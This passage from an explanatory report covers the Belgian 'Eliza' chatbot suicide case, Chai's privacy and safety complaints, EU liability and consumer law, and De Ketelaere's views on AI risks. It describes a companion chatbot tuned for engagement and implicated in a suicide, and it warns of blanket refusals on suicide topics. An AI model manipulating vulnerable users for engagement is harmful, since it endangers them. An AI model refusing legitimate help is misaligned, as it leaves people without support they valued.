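One of the serious arguments against the label is that nobody knows which chatbots it should cover. Even Tim Verheyden, the VRT journalist who doubted the simple version of Pierre's story, thought the question of how the law could give such a chatbot a higher risk rating was very pertinent. If the category covers all chatbots, a railway company has to treat its timetable assistant like software that screens job applicants. If it covers only chatbots that their makers present as friends or partners, it leaves out ChatGPT, which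 people also confide in and which is at the centre of the later lawsuits.

Some people also say that a chatbot helped them when they were suicidal. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a reader who had lost her partner to suicide and credited ChatGPT with saving her life. She could talk to it about her own suicidal thoughts without someone calling the police. Another reader reported getting more insight from it in a month than from five years of psychiatric appointments, and valued being able to use it at any hour without paying thirty dollars.

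Testimonials cannot show how often this happens, because people whom a chatbot failed may not be alive to write one. Newspaper reports of deaths have the opposite bias. Still, a company that fears heavy legal duties may decide that refusing all talk of suicide is cheapest, and the people who wrote the testimonials would lose something they valued. Products labelled high-risk are allowed under certain conditions, so regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to test for useless refusals as well as dangerous replies.

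Privacy is another worry. *OpenAI's Answer To ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (Techdirt, 2025) argues that demands for liability can backfire by pushing companies to monitor their users' conversations. Logging duties would raise the same concern. The objection is sound for police alerts, which would frighten off people like the reader who had lost her partner. It is less convincing for automatic checks inside the app, because Chai already collected signals from users' conversations to lengthen them, and an app can show a helpline number without any employee reading the conversation.

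It is also unclear whether the label would accomplish much, because companies check their own compliance for most uses on the high-risk list. A start-up with a handful of employees could have filled in the forms and launched the same Eliza. The label would have allowed an authority to inspect the company's compliance and punish failures afterwards, which is useful but much weaker than the approval a medicine needs.

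A narrow category for companion chatbots still seems worth creating. It would leave out many conversations with general assistants but cover products whose makers invite emotional attachment and earn money from it.

### Disclosure, liability and consumer law

The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine has applied since 2 August 2026. The letter's initiators had already explained why they expected little from it, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can even deepen a user's trust. In one experiment Krook describes, some participants took a chatbot for a human even though the researchers had explicitly identified it as a program. The duty protects people from fraud and embarrassment, but it changes nothing for someone in Pierre's position.

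De Ketelaere's other request was for awareness campaigns, which the Act does little to support. Its AI literacy provision covers the staff of organisations that supply or use AI. It does not cover family doctors whose patients regularly use companion chatbots, although health workers were the first people she wanted to inform.

She had complained to Lovens that in this system there was "no control, no responsibility". Six months before Pierre's story appeared, the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the plan.

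The loss matters less than it might seem in a case like this one, because a claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. Claire could have used the presumption to link Chai's negligence to Eliza's replies, but not to link those replies to her husband's death, which is the difficult part.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may do more for families in her position. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Someone will still have to decide what counts as a defect in a chatbot. Mindy Nunez Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University quoted by TU Dresden (2025), says that AI characters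 often escape safety checks because the law does not class them as products. She adds that clear standards are missing even where new rules do class them as products.

Consumer law is the other route. The SAICC, a collective to which De Ketelaere belongs, used it in a June 2023 complaint that accused Chai of inadequate safety "against both physical and mental harm". The Commission is now planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design in consumer products. The Centre for Future Generations wants it to close the gap that the AI Act leaves for consumer systems.

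This may be the most useful law for companion chatbots. A rule on addictive design could apply directly to how a company tunes its chatbot's replies. An inspector would ask whether the company rewards its model for keeping users in the conversation, and how it checks that heavy users are well. The inspector could answer both questions from company records, without having to establish why a particular man died.

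It would also cover newer ways of making money from these conversations. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, warned that shopping inside ChatGPT had created new ways to manipulate consumers, and that personalised advertising could follow. Chai made money from subscriptions, so it benefited when Pierre kept writing. A company that also sells advertising in its chatbot has a reason to influence what users buy, and it may be able to tell when they are lonely.

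## Her wider lectures and interviews on AI risks

De Ketelaere was warning the public about AI more than two years before she heard of Eliza, though not about chatbots. She traces her doubts to the COVID-19 lockdown of 2020, when she was writing a book and began to ask herself whether she had thought too much about the profit AI makes and too little about its effects on people and the planet. The book, *Mens versus machine* ("Human versus machine"), came out in Dutch that November, with French, English and German translations soon after. It addressed readers who thought AI had nothing to do with them, although AI already chose their supermarket offers and suggested their songs on Spotify. In one opinion piece in the Belgian press that year, she argued that AI needed a package leaflet like a medicine's, and in another she discussed its energy use.

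One of the book's examples is a recruitment system Amazon tried. A business adviser explains in *Podcast Mens versus machine*, from Flanders' innovation agency VLAIO, that Amazon had trained the system on the CVs of earlier recruits. For jobs such as programming these were mostly men, so the system marked women down. A programmer who checks only how well the system predicts past decisions will find nothing wrong, because the bias is in those decisions. Someone trained in the humanities is more likely to ask whose CVs the system was trained on. De Ketelaere therefore wanted companies to employ "AI translators", generalists who know enough about both the algorithms and the business to help the specialists understand each other.

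She was still asking for translators in November 2022, in an interview before a keynote at the European Parliament. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Demystifying artificial intelligence* (2022), she said that engineers, managers, lawyers and sociologists now sat around the same table without understanding one another, and that the public was often not at the table. She gave the example of Google's smart glasses, which she said people rejected because the designers had forgotten to include the community.

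She also wanted the public to know how AI works, and used a picture of a snowman to explain it. If she turned the picture upside down, a computer vision system no longer recognised the snowman, though a child would. In her view, the system had never learned the concept of a snowman. The example shows that a program can get the right answer for reasons unlike ours, but it is now poor evidence of a limit. A system trained on rotated pictures can recognise them, and current general-purpose models have little trouble with an upside-down snowman. Lessons like this need regular updating so that people aren't reassured by weaknesses that AI no longer has.

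The interview doesn't discuss people becoming attached to machines. When the interviewer raised the habit of treating AI as human, De Ketelaere talked about our arrogance toward animals and plants. Yet she had felt the attraction herself. She later told Pondering AI that while writing her book alone at night, she had started talking to her Google Assistant and had thought it was cool that it talked back. She seems to have turned this experience into a public warning only after Pierre's death.

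### The Safe AI Companion Collective

The case changed De Ketelaere's methods before it changed her lectures. In April 2023 she and Dewitte complained about Chai to the Belgian data protection authority. She also helped found the Safe AI Companion Collective (SAICC), which tries to hold the makers of companion chatbots to existing law. Its *About us* lists four members: De Ketelaere, Dewitte, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who had started the open letter with them, and Thomas Ghys, who runs a privacy audit platform.

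In their complaint to a privacy regulator about the suicide, Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applied to Chai because the company handled the data of people in Belgium. The regulation requires companies to assess the risks of processing personal data, including physical harm. They reasoned that Chai should therefore have assessed how its replies could harm a user before it started processing his messages. They saw no sign that it had done so.

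Their evidence of ordinary privacy breaches was more direct. They recorded the data that the app sent from an iPhone while no other app was active, and found advertising trackers. Some requests contained the phone's exact location, its battery level and a unique advertising identifier. They tested only one phone in one place, but that was enough to show that the trackers existed. Both app stores restricted Chai to people over 17, yet Rialan had told a newspaper in 2022 that its audience was "mostly teenagers". When a user said they were 13, the chatbot did not seem to adapt.

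Dewitte and De Ketelaere asked the authority to investigate, to restrict Chai's data processing at least temporarily, and to fine the company. They did not want a ban on generative AI, which they called a formidable tool. The second complaint went to the federal economy ministry in June. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* acknowledged that no safety standards for AI chatbots existed yet, and relied on the European Commission's general guidelines on dangerous products and trustworthy AI.

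In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained that Chai was chosen over a bigger company because it left part of the safety work to independent developers, whom it rewarded for engagement. He also quoted Beauchamp's admission on Reddit that the company had "not thought about" privacy. One of De Ketelaere's translators could probably have done little there, because a translator helps people who want to understand each other. Chai's small team had little reason to ask such questions, though a regulator can give it one.

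It is uncertain whether the Belgian Data Protection Authority (DPA) did so. act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*, a summary for lawyers, mentions that the DPA investigated a conversational AI app and persuaded an American company to change its privacy practices and appoint a permanent representative in the EU. This could be Chai, but the summary does not name the company, and the makers of Replika and Character.AI are also American. The AI case that the DPA highlighted in its own announcement, *The Belgian DPA publishes its Annual Report 2025* (2026), was its reprimand of the City of Antwerp for monitoring noise with voiceprints.

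Even if the company was Chai, the complainants got only better privacy two years later, much less than the safety assessment they had asked for. In Italy, however, the data protection authority fined the company behind Replika and ordered it to comply with the law, according to EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of European data protection authorities. The Italian authority had investigated Replika on its own initiative after press reports. Dewitte had complained in 2023 that the authority's earlier ban on Replika had produced only superficial fixes, including age checks that he called window dressing.

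### Humanlike machines and lonely users

De Ketelaere's general talks changed more slowly. In August 2023 the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age published a half-hour conversation with her, then a professor at Vlerick Business School, on trustworthy AI and the role of the engineer. The announced questions were mostly ones she had raised before, such as how much energy AI uses, who should be involved, and how they could understand each other. Dwengo, a non-profit that helps teachers bring AI and robotics into the classroom, advertised a benefit lecture by her near Ghent on 12 October. The flyer, Dwengo's *AI* (2023), describes generative AI as valuable for business and medical research, and names misuse and manipulation as risks.

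In her *Pondering AI* interview, De Ketelaere focused on the emotional side of AI risks. The interview probably dates from late 2024 or soon after, since the host introduces her as Belgium's IT personality of 2024 and she describes the AI Act, in force since that August, as "activated now". She called the arrival of generative AI just after the pandemic a "toxic mix" because people were lonely and used to living through their screens, and companies gave them a machine that talked like a person and whose answers were always meant to please them.

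Social media companies had competed for clicks and likes in what De Ketelaere called an attention economy. She saw it being replaced by an "intimacy economy", in which companies compete to have personal conversations with users. She no longer limited the danger to apps like Chai. Some European workers, she said, stayed at their desks at lunch to ask ChatGPT about their personal lives instead of eating with colleagues. A friend of hers answered question after question by consulting ChatGPT, until she asked him to put the phone away because she wanted him to think for himself and disagree with her.

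These are anecdotes, and she gave no figures for how common such behaviour is. Her explanation that chatbot conversations stimulate only dopamine, as at the start of a love affair, is a guess that she presented as fact. In the same interview she said that neuropsychiatrists did not know the long-term effects.

However, All Tech Is Human's *What are the most important issues with AI companions* reports that some users with social anxiety or bad experiences in past relationships find companion chatbots a safe place to heal, and that such chatbots have eased suicidal thoughts in lonely users. If so, De Ketelaere's claim that AI will never replicate a real human relationship may be true but settle little, because for a person with nobody to call, the alternative to the chatbot is talking to no one.

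The Safe AI Companion Collective (SAICC) accepts that companion chatbots "undoubtedly" have the potential to fight loneliness or boost confidence. De Ketelaere compared them to wine. She said she can refuse a second glass, and she uses ChatGPT every day and knows when to stop, but someone going through a difficult time may not. This comparison is more careful than the open letter's claim that everyone is vulnerable. De Ketelaere has not turned against the technology, and her current workshops teach companies both to find tasks they can automate and to look for ethical risks early.

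### Leaflets, nesting dolls and open models

De Ketelaere told *Pondering AI* that when she asks her audiences, nearly everyone says they have used ChatGPT but nobody has read its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its limits. She suspects that companies list everything that could go wrong in these documents so that they can point to them later. She would prefer something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, which tells patients how to recognise a problem and what to do about it without making them learn the chemistry.

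A leaflet would be an improvement, but Pierre's case shows its limits. His trouble developed over six weeks, long after anyone would have put a leaflet away. It might have helped Claire more, because she had no reason to think his typing was dangerous. So the most promising part of De Ketelaere's literacy work is probably the part aimed at bystanders. She said the SAICC supports initiatives that show parents and teachers, for example, that Snapchat switches on a companion chatbot automatically, and what it may mean when a child withdraws into such conversations.

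De Ketelaere compared AI to a Russian nesting doll to show why it is so hard to explain. The smallest doll is an algorithm that produces a number, such as a 93 percent probability that a message is spam. A larger doll turns the number into a decision, such as hiding every message above 90 percent, and other engineers add further layers around it. The customer sees only the outermost painted doll. De Ketelaere thinks the fault usually lies in the layers when something goes wrong, although people blame "the AI".

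The comparison is useful for Eliza because its layers came from EleutherAI, Chai and perhaps a user. *Companionship without privacy* contrasts this with Inflection, which controls every step of its own chatbot. But De Ketelaere understates the risks of the smallest doll, the language model. It is much more than a simple formula that outputs a number, and it can be harmful before anyone builds anything around it. She and Dewitte had warned the regulator in their complaint of GPT-J's "high degree of bias and toxicity".

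De Ketelaere has doubts about openly released models such as GPT-J. Engineers share their work because they are proud of it, she said, and forget that people with other moral standards can download it too. She thought it would be "very helpful" to put some models back behind an API, which lets outsiders use a model without getting a copy and lets the developer refuse or cut off users. Her example was OpenAI, which released GPT-2 openly but made people explain why they wanted access to GPT-3. It then opened ChatGPT to everyone, in her view because of investors and competition.

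De Ketelaere's example mixes up two kinds of openness. Anyone could use ChatGPT, but nobody outside OpenAI could copy the model, so the company could still change it or shut it down. Once Chai had its own copy of GPT-J, EleutherAI could not change that copy or shut it down. Her worry that people get hooked on free products, as they would on free alcohol, applies to ChatGPT, while her worry about losing track of who does what with a model applies to GPT-J.

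De Ketelaere and Dewitte could list the sources of GPT-J's published training data, but they complained that Chai's app was difficult to examine because it was not open source. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death suggests that a closed model is not necessarily safe. When the host of *Pondering AI* suggested that closing models might not prevent harm, De Ketelaere agreed that it was "not as easy as that". She only thought that leaving everything open was probably not the best way.

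### Energy use

De Ketelaere was concerned about energy use before the case, and the case seems not to have changed that. In 2022 she told the European Science-Media Hub that AI and the internet of things together caused about 2 percent of CO2 emissions, roughly as much as airlines. The figure includes connected devices such as thermostats and doorbells, so it gives little indication of AI's share.

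De Ketelaere told *Pondering AI* that known techniques could easily cut an AI system's energy use by 40 or 50 percent. Developers can start from an already trained model. They can also prune a neural network, removing connections that contribute almost nothing to the result, so that the computer does fewer calculations. Another option is to train models during the day, when there is solar power, although many engineers still prefer the night because electricity used to be cheaper then. She said the large companies do not promote such methods because they do not profit from them.

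That last point is doubtful, since a company that pays for its own electricity has good reason to save it. But if each answer takes half the energy and people ask for twice as many, total consumption stays the same. According to EPFL EcoCloud's *Prof. Babak Falsafi was consulted by the Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (2025), more efficient algorithms are unlikely to change AI's huge energy use, and Alphabet alone planned to invest 75 billion dollars in AI that year.

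Heck (2026), in *Today's AI business models are so 19th century*, counters that AI has no fundamental energy problem, because chips keep improving and the energy needed for computing keeps falling. This is a good reason not to treat today's consumption per answer as permanent, but, as with De Ketelaere's techniques, total use falls only if efficiency grows faster than demand. Mannens (2026), in *Could the success of AI make us consciously choose greener*, asks whether people might deliberately prefer greener AI to bigger AI. Without some such restraint, a year or two of growth could cancel out De Ketelaere's 40 or 50 percent saving.

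She also exaggerated when she said that any use of AI is bad for the planet because it consumes electricity. The adviser on VLAIO's podcast described companies that use AI to cool their freezers further when their solar panels produce a lot of power. De Ketelaere's own thesis, on predicting energy consumption with neural networks, was about the same kind of benefit.

### The race toward human intelligence

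De Ketelaere believes that AI developers are racing toward human intelligence and will never reach it. She told *Pondering AI* that this is because nobody has settled what intelligence is or fully understands the brain. She compared the race to the Tower of Babel, except that in AI there is no God to make the builders stop and decide what they are trying to reach.

Her reasons do not support the word "impossible". Without a definition of intelligence, engineers may not be able to say exactly when they have matched it, but they can keep building systems that do more of what people do, just as people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. In 2022 she listed creativity, generalisation and causal reasoning among the things humans excel at, and AI has advanced a great deal in all three since then.

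She also asked why so much money goes into copying things people can already do, such as talking and drawing, an objection that would apply even if the race could be won. She would rather see engineers learn from abilities that humans lack. A hundred birds can fly together without colliding, for example, while the four drones in her lab crash into each other, and dogs can smell illness. She complained that researchers who study intelligence in nature cannot get funding. Her priorities are reasonable, but the choice is less stark than she suggests. The neural networks she wants to move away from can also find patterns in data that no human could perceive, and in the same interview she praised AI for showing people what the human brain cannot see.

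In these interviews she does not predict that AI will escape human control or cause human extinction. She came closest to the subject in 2022, when European Science-Media Hub asked her what does not work when the arts deal with AI. She answered that stories in which robots take over the world are "so far away from reality", and that she had never seen them start a serious debate. She was judging science fiction as a way to teach the public, so the remark is not a considered answer to researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI. She later complained about a race without a destination, but she was criticising haste and poor choices and did not connect the race to a takeover.

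Her doubts about humanlike intelligence would not remove that worry, because a system can be hard to control without thinking like a person. Similarly, De Ketelaere's birds fly better than anything in her lab without having human intelligence.
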